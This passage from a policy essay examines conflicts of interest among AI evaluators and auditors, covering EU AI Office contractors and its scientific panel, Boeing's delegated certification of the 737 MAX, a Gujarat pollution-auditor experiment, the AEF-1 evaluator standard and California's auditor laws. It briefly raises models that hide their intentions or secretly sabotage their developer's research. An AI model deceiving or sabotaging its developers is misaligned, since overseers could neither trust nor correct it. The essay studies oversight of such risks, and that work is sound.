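The Commission hired a consortium of two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), to support the drafting. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave the firm a partner award in late 2024, during the drafting. Accenture, which sells AI services and works closely with several model developers, had bought Intellera in April 2024. Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft were corporate members of CEPS, at €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

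Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has advised the European Parliament on the subject, told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. They do under the National Academies' definition, because the firms had a financial reason to please companies whose rules they were helping to prepare. How much this mattered depends on the firms' tasks, which, according to insiders, were organising meetings, collecting questions, and reviewing or summarising written comments. Organising meetings offers little scope for bias, but summarising comments offers more, because a consultant could tone down a criticism before it reached the drafters.

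The Commission's tender had ruled out bidders with conflicting interests that might harm their work. The campaigners asked the Commission about the ties and got no reply before they published. Wavestone cited its clients' privacy, and the other two firms did not answer. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. An earlier inquiry by the Ombudsman had led the EU to change its procurement law to exclude bidders with professional conflicts of interest, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ethics standards in the EU administration*. The Commission could have answered much of the complaint by publishing the ties each firm had declared and the tasks each carried out.

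In September 2026 the Ombudsman also opened an inquiry into a more senior appointment outside the AI Office, the Commission's choice of Jim Hagemann Snabe as its AI envoy. Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which has a large stake in the AI market (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). The Commission has much stricter rules for the scientists who advise the AI Office.

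### The scientific panel

On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to two-year terms on a scientific panel, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise the AI Office and national authorities on AI models, systemic risks and evaluation methods. The members include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the University of Cambridge.

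*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. The Commission selects members from people who answer a public call, and considers nationality as well as expertise and independence. If suitable people apply, each of the 27 EU countries and three associated ones must have at least one member, which accounts for half the seats. At least four-fifths of members must come from those 30 countries. This leaves at most 12 seats for everyone else, including Americans and Britons, although the largest frontier AI companies are American.

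During their term, members may not work for a company that provides AI systems or models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publicly declare any other interest that might reasonably appear to compromise them, including those of close family. These rules are stricter than what Britain's taskforce disclosed about its members in 2023. But the regulation sets no waiting period for people who left a company before they applied, and it does not expressly ban shares. It also doesn't settle what happens when a member's employer has an agreement with a company, which matters because evaluators such as Apollo and METR work with the companies they assess.

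A secretariat run by the AI Office and the Commission's research service identifies and manages conflicts of interest. The Commission considers them when it assigns a task, and must relieve a member of a task if a separate job evaluating a model would compromise it. The regulation leaves the details to the panel's rules of procedure, including whether a member with a conflict can vote.

The panel's main power is to send the office a "qualified alert" about a possible systemic risk. That takes a simple majority, or 31 of the 60 members. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to act on the alert or close it. The panel can also ask for a company's documents if a third of its members, or 20, agree, but the office decides whether to pass on the request.

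Only the member leading a task and up to two colleagues may see the documents. If an alert relied on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 members voting for it would have to trust the colleagues who had seen them. METR's readers are in a similar position because of redactions, but the panel members are specialists and can question their colleagues. The limit protects trade secrets, but it makes a conflict of interest among the members with access far more serious than one among the rest of the panel. Members are paid only for tasks the office has requested, so preparing an alert on their own initiative would be unpaid.

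### Contractors and evaluators

The office buys some of the expertise it lacks. In May 2025 the Commission invited bids for €9 million of technical help, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Five of the six parts of the work cover particular dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and social harms. The sixth covers software for testing AI agents. According to the tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors develop private tests for the Commission, carry out difficult evaluations on request and brief the office on new models.

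The nonprofit FAR.AI leads the group that won the AI Office's three-year contract on weapons risks. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners, and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation contract. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won the contract on social harms after helping the office prepare the code of practice. METR also has a contract with the office.

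If all six parts last three years and cost the same, each contractor has

€9,000,000 ÷ (6 × 3) = €500,000

a year to spend. That would pay for little more than one researcher at the top of METR's salary range, so contractors with other customers will find the work easier to take on. Some of those customers may be the companies they assess.

SecureBio is an example. It won a similar contract from the American centre, as SecureBio (2026) announced. It is also one of the evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Its public contracts make it less dependent on any one company, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with both. The tender notice does not list which ties to AI companies would disqualify a bidder. The Commission's rules for outside experts differ with the job:

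| Role | Rule on ties to AI companies | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the scientific panel | No job with a provider during the term, and no contract that could affect independence | Shares, earlier jobs, an employer's contracts |
| Expert appointed to evaluate a model | The Commission must consider shared owners, staff or resources, and contracts over at least the past 12 months | Whether any of these disqualifies the expert |
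| Bidder for EU contracts | Procurement law excludes professional conflicts of interest | Which ties count as a conflict |

A company can object to an expert the Commission appoints to evaluate its model, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the company clearly proves that they do not meet the criteria. OpenAI, by contrast, approves each member of Transluce's team. If the Commission pays an expert and the company cannot withdraw their access, the expert would face neither of the financial pressures in the earlier $300,000 example, unless they also wanted voluntary work from the company.

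Under the code of practice, companies also bring in outside evaluators themselves. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the code requires independent assessment only in certain circumstances. A company that has signed the code may therefore sometimes rely on its own tests. They worry that small assessors will depend on fees from the companies, and propose paying them from a common fund instead.

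The Commission also controls what the public learns from an evaluation it orders, so a company can't edit the findings as OpenAI edited the report on the Hugging Face break-in. But the public might still learn less than it did from that report, because the Commission's experts must keep sensitive information confidential and EU law protects business secrets.

### What legal power cannot replace

The office depends much less on companies' goodwill than METR does. A company cannot quietly leave an evaluation by the office, as it could have left METR's pilot, or refuse access to its next model because it disliked the last report. When investigators at OpenAI found that most of the relevant transcripts were missing, they had to hope for another invitation, whereas the office could demand the missing transcripts.

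But somebody has to notice that records are missing. A formal request must specify what information the company should supply, which is difficult for a regulator that doesn't know what the company keeps. The size of the fine is little help if the office cannot recognise an incomplete answer. Suppose that a company with a turnover of €50 billion holds back an important internal test. The maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. If the company sees a 10% chance that the office will notice, and expects the maximum fine if it does, the expected cost of hiding the test is

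0.10 × €1,500,000,000 = €150,000,000

With a 60% chance, it would be €900 million. The numbers are invented, but on these assumptions hiring a few more skilled staff could deter the company as much as making the fine six times as large. The office's whistleblower tool might also help, since an employee may know about a test that no outsider would think to ask for.

The office also needs people who can interpret what it receives. Even METR needed help from Anthropic's employees to interpret the company's data. Articles 91 and 92 entitle the office to information and access to the model, but do not expressly entitle it to interview engineers, and a legal order is a poor way to get a frank explanation of an ambiguous result. An office with its own experts in training large models could test such explanations against the data. Its safety unit is currently strongest in cybersecurity, which is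 more useful for judging whether someone could steal a model than for judging whether the model is hiding something.

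## Boeing's certifiers and Gujarat's pollution auditors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has had legal power over aircraft makers for far longer than the AI Office has had over AI companies. Nobody can sell or fly a new airliner in the United States until the FAA has certified it. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, after Boeing employees had carried out most of the certification tasks on the agency's behalf. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

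In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Researchers took that choice away from about half of the factories in an experiment, so we know much more about cause and effect there than in the Boeing case.

### How Boeing employees came to act for the FAA

American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified outsiders, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, gives the usual reasons, which are that the FAA has limited staff and that a manufacturer's engineers know their own product better than officials do. The FAA came to rely more on delegation as aircraft grew more complex. Aviation authorities in other countries also delegate.

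The FAA used to appoint individual engineers as certifiers, and a contact at the agency oversaw each one's work. In 2005 it set up a programme that authorises whole companies instead, which let Boeing appoint and manage about 1,500 certifiers of its own. They represented the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them. They went through Boeing managers rather than directly to the agency's specialists, which spared the specialists a great many enquiries. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that certifiers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check had gone.

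The certification of the 737 MAX went roughly as follows:

1. In January 2012 Boeing applied to have the MAX approved as a new version of an existing aircraft, according to the Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the inspector general's office that audits the FAA. The FAA had certified the first 737 in 1967.
2. The FAA chose which tasks to delegate. The programme was intended for familiar, low-risk designs, so that the FAA could concentrate on anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks (32%). By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).
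3. Boeing's certifiers used tests and inspections to decide whether the parts they were responsible for met the FAA's standards.
4. The FAA reviewed their work, looking hardest at what it considered risky, and issued the certificate.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had between 42 and 45 staff. About 24 were engineers, or one for every 60 Boeing certifiers, and only six were senior. An international team that reviewed the MAX's certification at the FAA's request doubted that the office had enough people or experience even for the tasks it had not delegated. The team also thought the engineers might have lacked the insight to assess the MAX because they had been so little involved with it. Delegating work for lack of expertise may therefore keep a regulator from developing that expertise.

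### What the FAA did not learn about the flight-control software

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On both flights that crashed, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

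People at Boeing had known about several of the dangers for years.

| When | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic"; federal guidelines assume four seconds | Four certifiers knew of this, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
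| June 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training | A certifier approved the plan; the committee has no evidence that the FAA heard of it |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speed | Flight-test staff knew, but certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not |
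| 2016 | A certifier raised concerns about false sensor readings and repeated activation | The certifier did not tell the FAA |

The information about the FAA's flight-test staff comes from Courthouse News's report on the inspector general's 2020 timeline. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing never submitted certification documents on the changes that made MCAS more powerful. Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

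The certifiers had real expertise, and one of them identified, two years in advance, the problems that would bring down both aircraft. But the warning went to Boeing, which had a schedule to meet, and the FAA's rules did not require the certifier to tell the agency. The committee concedes that not all of the certifiers' failures to report problems to the FAA broke the rules. The case supports the claim that regulators need the builders' knowledge, but it also shows that regulators can use that knowledge only if someone passes it on to them.

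A conflict of interest does not explain everything that went wrong. The FAA's flight-test staff did not work for Boeing, yet what they knew about the redesign did not reach their colleagues. The FAA had also originally kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself and only delegated it later. According to the international reviewers, the FAA's specialists would probably have recognised the danger if they had known the details. That is plausible, but the reviewers made this judgement after two crashes, when they already knew that MCAS was dangerous.

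### Pressure on the certifiers

In November 2016, at the height of the work on the MAX, Boeing surveyed its certifiers. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The House committee got the survey from a whistleblower. Two former heads of the MAX programme said they had known about it but did not consider pressure a significant problem.

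Some certifiers had two incompatible jobs. One engineer told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to test engines on behalf of the FAA while preparing the same engines to pass.

The FAA knew about the problem before it certified the MAX. In December 2015 it settled 13 enforcement cases and investigations against Boeing, having found that some employees who should have represented the FAA were representing the company instead. Boeing paid $12 million, about 0.015% of the more than $80 billion in gross profits it made over the period when most of the violations took place. It would owe up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. The Washington Post reported in June 2019 that Boeing had failed to meet some of its obligations and that the FAA had not demanded the money.

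Some FAA employees also felt outmatched. In a survey of the agency's safety staff in 2019 and 2020, one employee compared meetings with Boeing to bringing toy weapons to a knife fight. Of the respondents who worked on aircraft certification, 56% thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. But only a quarter of the staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more willing to do so.

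The committee's Democratic staff call all this regulatory capture. There is some evidence of the influence and intent that Carpenter and Moss require. A Boeing employee co-chaired the 2012 advisory committee whose recommendations led the FAA to expand delegation. FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own specialists over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. But Congress had instructed the FAA to work with industry, and the agency had its own reasons to delegate. If this was capture, it was probably the weak kind, which calls for repairing regulation rather than abolishing it.

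Republicans on the committee put it more mildly. Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing* (2020) quotes two of them as saying that the FAA had followed its process but needed to re-evaluate its assumptions. In February 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG agreed that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but found that it did not ensure that Boeing's certifiers were independent enough. For a regulator, a flawed process is more worrying than a broken rule, because stricter compliance would not have helped.

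### The reforms of 2020 and the return of delegation

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the agency a say in which certifiers they appoint. It also allows larger fines for companies that put undue pressure on certifiers, as Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* explains. In February 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases involving such pressure.

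The FAA had approved a corrected MAX in November 2020, shortly before the act passed. This time it did not delegate the decision about whether the design changes met its rules, according to HSToday. But a Senate Commerce Committee inquiry found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots react when MCAS fails. A regulator's own tests are not independent if the company can still influence them.

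The certifiers' situation did not improve quickly. The FAA interviewed a group of them from May to July 2021, and 35% voiced concerns that their working environment did not support their authority, World of Aviation reported. Ian Won, who then ran the FAA's Boeing office, wrote that the company's structure gave "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence", according to Stars and Stripes (2021). The inspector general still lists two of the 14 recommendations from the February 2021 audit as open. One is for the FAA to update its rule for adding new technology to old designs, as happened with MCAS.

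The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* describes how FAA officials tried to restore this right in August 2023. The inspector general found that the officials had no objective criteria, that problems in 737 inspections were increasing, and that the decision on the 787 rested on three inspections. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-air, which stopped the plan.

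From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) found that production quality was comparable whichever of them issued the certificates, and on 20 July 2026 it again let Boeing certify every new MAX and 787. This was a sensible way to test delegation, and much better than relying on three inspections. But Boeing knew about the comparison and had good reason to be careful during it, and the FAA's announcement gives no figures. The trial also provides little evidence about failures like MCAS, a design flaw that could crash an aircraft built exactly to specification.

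In November 2026 the inspector general opened a new audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

The main argument for keeping some delegation is that the FAA has far fewer certification engineers than Boeing. The travel blog View from the Wing puts the numbers at about 400 for the FAA and at least 40,000 for Boeing. Delegation has also coexisted with an excellent safety record. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, and from 2010 to 2018 American airlines had a single passenger death. FAA leaders often cited that record, even after the MAX crashes, but it excludes all 346 people who died in those crashes because they weren't flying on American airlines.

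Nobody has seriously shown how the FAA could do all of Boeing's certification work itself. But it could keep the work on the new and dangerous parts, as was originally intended, and make sure certifiers can speak to it directly.

### Factories that chose their own auditors

In Gujarat the conflict of interest was simpler. Since 1996 a court order has required factories that could cause heavy pollution to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the factory's air and water, and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban them for false reports.

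The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the audit results were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but collecting the required samples at a typical factory cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors could therefore hardly have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they designed with the regulator. It covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 under a new arrangement and left 240 under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

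- **Assignment:** the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- **Payment:** a central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- **Repeat measurements:** engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat measurements.

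The last part did not raise average pay. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000:

(0.50 × 52,500) + (0.25 × 40,000) + (0.25 × 35,000) = 45,000

At the end of the second year, the colleges also took surprise measurements at factories under the old arrangement so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in both groups.

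### What happened to the reports and the pollution

The factories chose their own auditors, who reported that 93% of the factories met the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would look neither illegal nor suspiciously low.

Across all pollutants, the old arrangement produced false reports of compliance for about 29% of readings. The new one reduced this by 23.4 percentage points:

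23.4 ÷ 28.8 ≈ 81%

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned it to the factory. The reduction therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This is probably the best evidence in any of these cases that a conflict of interest is a feature of a person's situation rather than their character. Some false reporting continued under the new arrangement. Auditors reported 39% of their particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

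About six months after the last audits, the factories were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, so the true effect could be quite large or close to zero. Part of the difference comes from a few very dirty factories under the old arrangement. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

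The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished factories. It threatened to close factories or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The dirtiest factories therefore had the most to fear from an honest report, and they cleaned up the most. Honest reports seem to have reduced pollution because the regulator was willing to act on them.

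The researchers estimate that the new arrangement cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. They were also testing their own reform, like inventors who test their own defences for neural networks, although the colleges took most of the measurements.

### Why the experiment cannot separate the parts

Every factory in the new arrangement got the whole package, so the experiment shows the effect of the package, not of any one part. To test the parts separately, the researchers would have needed a group of factories for each one, and with 473 factories the groups would have been too small for useful estimates.

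Some parts might also be useless on their own. If factories could choose their auditors, auditors paid from a central pool would still have a reason to be lenient, because a factory might choose them again. If nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the results.

Bonuses for accuracy are a partial exception because they started a year later. Reported pollution under the new arrangement had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories when the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest. However, the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random, so another change at the start of the year could have contributed.

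The experiment is therefore weak evidence for pooled payment alone, which some people propose for AI evaluators. The new arrangement also required factories to accept the auditor they were assigned, and pooled payment by itself cannot guarantee that access.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Pollution auditing is easier than frontier AI evaluation in most of the ways that mattered for the experiment. Aircraft certification lies somewhere in between.

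| | Pollution in Gujarat | Aircraft design | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an agreed measure? | Yes, a concentration compared with a legal limit | Partly; there are legal standards, but they rely on assumptions such as pilots' reaction times | For a few narrow tests |
| Are there enough qualified outsiders? | Yes, more auditors volunteered than the experiment could use | No, the manufacturer employs most of the experts | No, only a few small organisations |
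| Must the company let them in? | Yes | Yes | In the EU; in the US and Britain only by agreement |

Repeating a measurement is a useful check only when people agree on how to measure. Two colleges that sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, so a large gap suggests that the auditor cheated or was careless. But two competent teams could honestly disagree about whether a model hides its intentions, just as METR's staff disagreed about Anthropic's progress. If a regulator paid AI evaluators for matching a second team, they might learn to predict the other team's opinion.

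A regulator could still repeat the simpler parts of an AI evaluation. A second team could check whether a reported jailbreak works on the same version of the model, or whether the evaluator ran the tests in its report. Even simple checks like these would have caught many of Gujarat's auditors.

Random assignment would be harder. It works when dozens of firms can do the same job, and 42 audit firms were active in the first year of the experiment. An AI evaluator may need weeks to understand one company's data, so frequent changes would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues similarly note that financial auditors might need assignments longer than a year because they have to learn a client's books. But a regulator could choose the evaluator by some other method, and that alone would prevent a company from picking a lenient one.

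The Boeing case resembles frontier AI more closely than the Gujarat case does, because the regulator depended on the builders' knowledge. The FAA's programme was supposed to delegate what everyone already understood. Very little about a new frontier model is that well understood, so a regulator could safely leave less to the company.

The restrictions on communication are also similar. Boeing's certifiers communicated with the FAA through the company's managers, and OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may interview. Both restrictions have respectable reasons, such as saving specialists' time or protecting secrets, but the certifier's warning about MCAS never reached the FAA.

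AI is also harder to regulate than aircraft in some ways. Airliners change slowly, and a crash is impossible to overlook. Investigators found the faulty sensor and MCAS within months, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash. If an AI model helped someone make a weapon or secretly sabotaged its developer's research, people might take much longer to find out and might never agree on the cause. AI regulators may therefore lack the clear evidence of failure that forced the FAA to take work back from Boeing.

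The FAA also had about 45 people to oversee Boeing alone, and decades of experience with the company. The AI Office's safety and compliance units had 71 people in August 2026 to oversee more than 30 companies. These units have the legal power to demand more information than Boeing's certifiers gave the FAA, but they could easily repeat the FAA's mistake of delegating the hardest questions, because they have too few people who can answer them.

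## Written rules for independent evaluators

The Boeing certifier who saw the danger in MCAS two years early warned the company but not the FAA. This broke no rule, so the exact wording of such rules matters. AI evaluators have few rules, and NPR describes them as working without a uniform set, in a lopsided relationship with the companies they assess. Some evaluators wrote their own rules in December 2025, and California put other rules into law in September 2026.

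### AEF-1 and the September letter

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of organisations that test AI. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs it. Other founding members include METR, SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and a group at Princeton University. On 4 December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages with a checklist that evaluators fill in themselves. METR used it for the Frontier Risk Report, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office endorsed its key provisions.

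The AI Evaluator Forum went further in its open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, written after several chief executives had called for embedded evaluators. More than 200 people eventually signed the letter. The table compares the standard, as SecureBio applies it, with the letter.

| Subject | AEF-1 | The letter |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The company under test must not control the evaluator | No frontier company may own or govern the evaluator |
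| Payment | Allowed if it doesn't depend on the results | The same, but the evaluator may have no other significant business with frontier companies |
| Editorial control | The evaluator chooses the methods and writes the conclusions; the company can point out confidential material | Full editorial control; redactions only for a limited time and to protect listed interests |
| Access | Enough for the task, with any shortage disclosed | Equal to that of highly privileged employees, with private conversations with staff |
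| Disclosure | Conflicts of interest, methods and access | The same, plus the terms of the evaluation and disagreements between evaluators |

The ban on other business would rule out Accenture as an evaluator of Anthropic, since Accenture also helps Anthropic win customers. The Enron case supports the ban. Koivula and Tlaie recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions from consulting for Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud.

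The letter limits redaction less than it first seems to. It lets companies redact to protect intellectual property, among other interests, so Anthropic could probably still have temporarily removed most of what it cut from METR's November report. The letter also calls for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, but does not expressly call for letting an evaluator who publishes bad news test the next model.

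Many of the signatories have an interest in the outcome, including the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and SaferAI, which would be candidates for the work. Large consultancies usually have other business with technology companies, so the conditions would exclude some of the nonprofits' strongest competitors. But the conditions are sensible regardless of who benefits, and people with no evaluation business also signed, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

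Nobody enforces either document. SecureBio writes that it follows AEF-1 in every model assessment and that developers have no authority to redact unfavourable findings. Yet it is reviewing part of Anthropic's risk report under terms that require Anthropic's approval to publish. A review of a report may not count as a model assessment, but a reader who knew only SecureBio's principles would not expect such terms. Outsiders can rarely check whether evaluators follow the rules. When Adan and colleagues applied AEF-1 to real evaluation projects, they had to judge access and independence from visible signs because the contracts were secret.

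### Bak-Coleman's objections

On 28 November, Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the studies of company influence on social media research, wrote about the Forum's twelve members in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). He writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that pay for evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy, later worked for a grant-maker, and now runs Guidelight, a Forum member. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. He also applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew every conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

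His map of these ties shows connections rather than influence, and he says it is about structure and public trust, not anyone's intentions. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable foundations. That makes a difference, because those donors no longer get richer when the shares rise, but their foundations still have more to give away.

The only reply Bak-Coleman reports came from some people involved in the project, who pointed him to AEF-1. On 3 December, he called it full of loopholes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). He contrasts its 19 pages with the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' single page on conflicts of interest. That is a little unfair, since most of AEF-1's subjects, such as access and methods, have nothing to do with conflicts. His comparisons of particular rules are more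 useful.

Evaluators using AEF-1's checklist state whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company under test or a direct competitor. They can truthfully answer no even if one of them left the company last month or has a job offer from it. METR answered no in its November report, although it separately disclosed that one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman adds two more cases. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't mention his old job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its GPT-4o system card, then co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the same model.

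AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, which plainly covers discussions about a job. The gap is in the checklist, which asks only about current jobs, and busy people will mostly disclose only what it asks about. Journals such as *PNAS* avoid this problem by also asking about recent years.

The rule on control has a similar gap. It applies only to the company being tested, so OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaking the rule, though the evaluator would have to disclose OpenAI's shares. The problem is plausible, since Goodfire is assessing OpenAI and Anthropic is one of its investors. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.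 The Forum's September letter partly closes the gap by ruling out ownership by any frontier company, but a minority stake like Anthropic's in Goodfire may not count as ownership.

AEF-1 covers shares that an evaluator's spouse, partner or dependant holds directly. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and whose father has invested in the same company. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the checklist would reveal either tie. Members of the EU's scientific panel must declare the relevant interests of close family, which would probably reveal both. Friendships are harder to regulate in such a small field. A rule that excluded everyone with a friend at a frontier company might leave hardly anyone who could do the work.

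The father's charity also funds the evaluator in this example, and AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose what their donors own. The same few donors support much of the field. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, a study of evaluators, acknowledges funding from Good Ventures and Schmidt Sciences. Good Ventures is one of the grant-makers linked to Dustin Moskovitz, an Anthropic shareholder, and Schmidt Sciences also gives to METR. An evaluator could ask its largest donors about their stakes in AI companies and publish the answers.

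Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is the hardest to answer. Every evaluator that depends on a company's permission hopes to be let back in, so disclosing this would tell readers little about any particular report. A better checklist can't fix the problem, because someone with power over the company would have to guarantee future access.

Better questions also don't ensure honest answers. Bak-Coleman led a study of social media research which found that many papers didn't disclose their authors' company ties, even though the leading journals had the kind of rule he recommends. Still, adding a few lines to the checklist would address most of his other objections, and the Forum has little reason not to.

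### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Evaluators' conflicts of interest had been disputed in California before. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. One of the bill's sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that the researcher Dan Hendrycks runs. Hendrycks also held shares in Gray Swan, the security firm whose products test and protect AI models. Critics said he could profit from the demand the bill would create.

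Hendrycks gave up his shares. He told TechCrunch that he wanted to send a clear signal, and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same.

The challenge was fair, because investors in AI companies had a financial interest in defeating the bill. But he had a conflict of his own regardless of what his opponents owned, and it would have been better to sell the shares before backing the bill. Selling them removed his financial stake but didn't settle whether the bill was good. Newsom vetoed the bill for a reason unrelated to Gray Swan. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he thought it applied strict standards based on a model's size without enough regard for where people used it.

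### Who may audit AI in California

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two narrower laws. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that their supporters spoke of stopping the industry from grading its own homework. The laws regulate auditors, but despite the headline, neither requires a developer to have an audit.

SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential, the independent verification organisation. The text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant:

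- can assess the risks of an AI system and explain its methods
- has staff with enough technical expertise
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- is free from the assessed company's control and doesn't depend on it for its operations or management.

An organisation may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation on grounds including conflicts that impair its independence, false statements in its reports and lapses in cybersecurity. Each organisation must report once a year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the original for five years.

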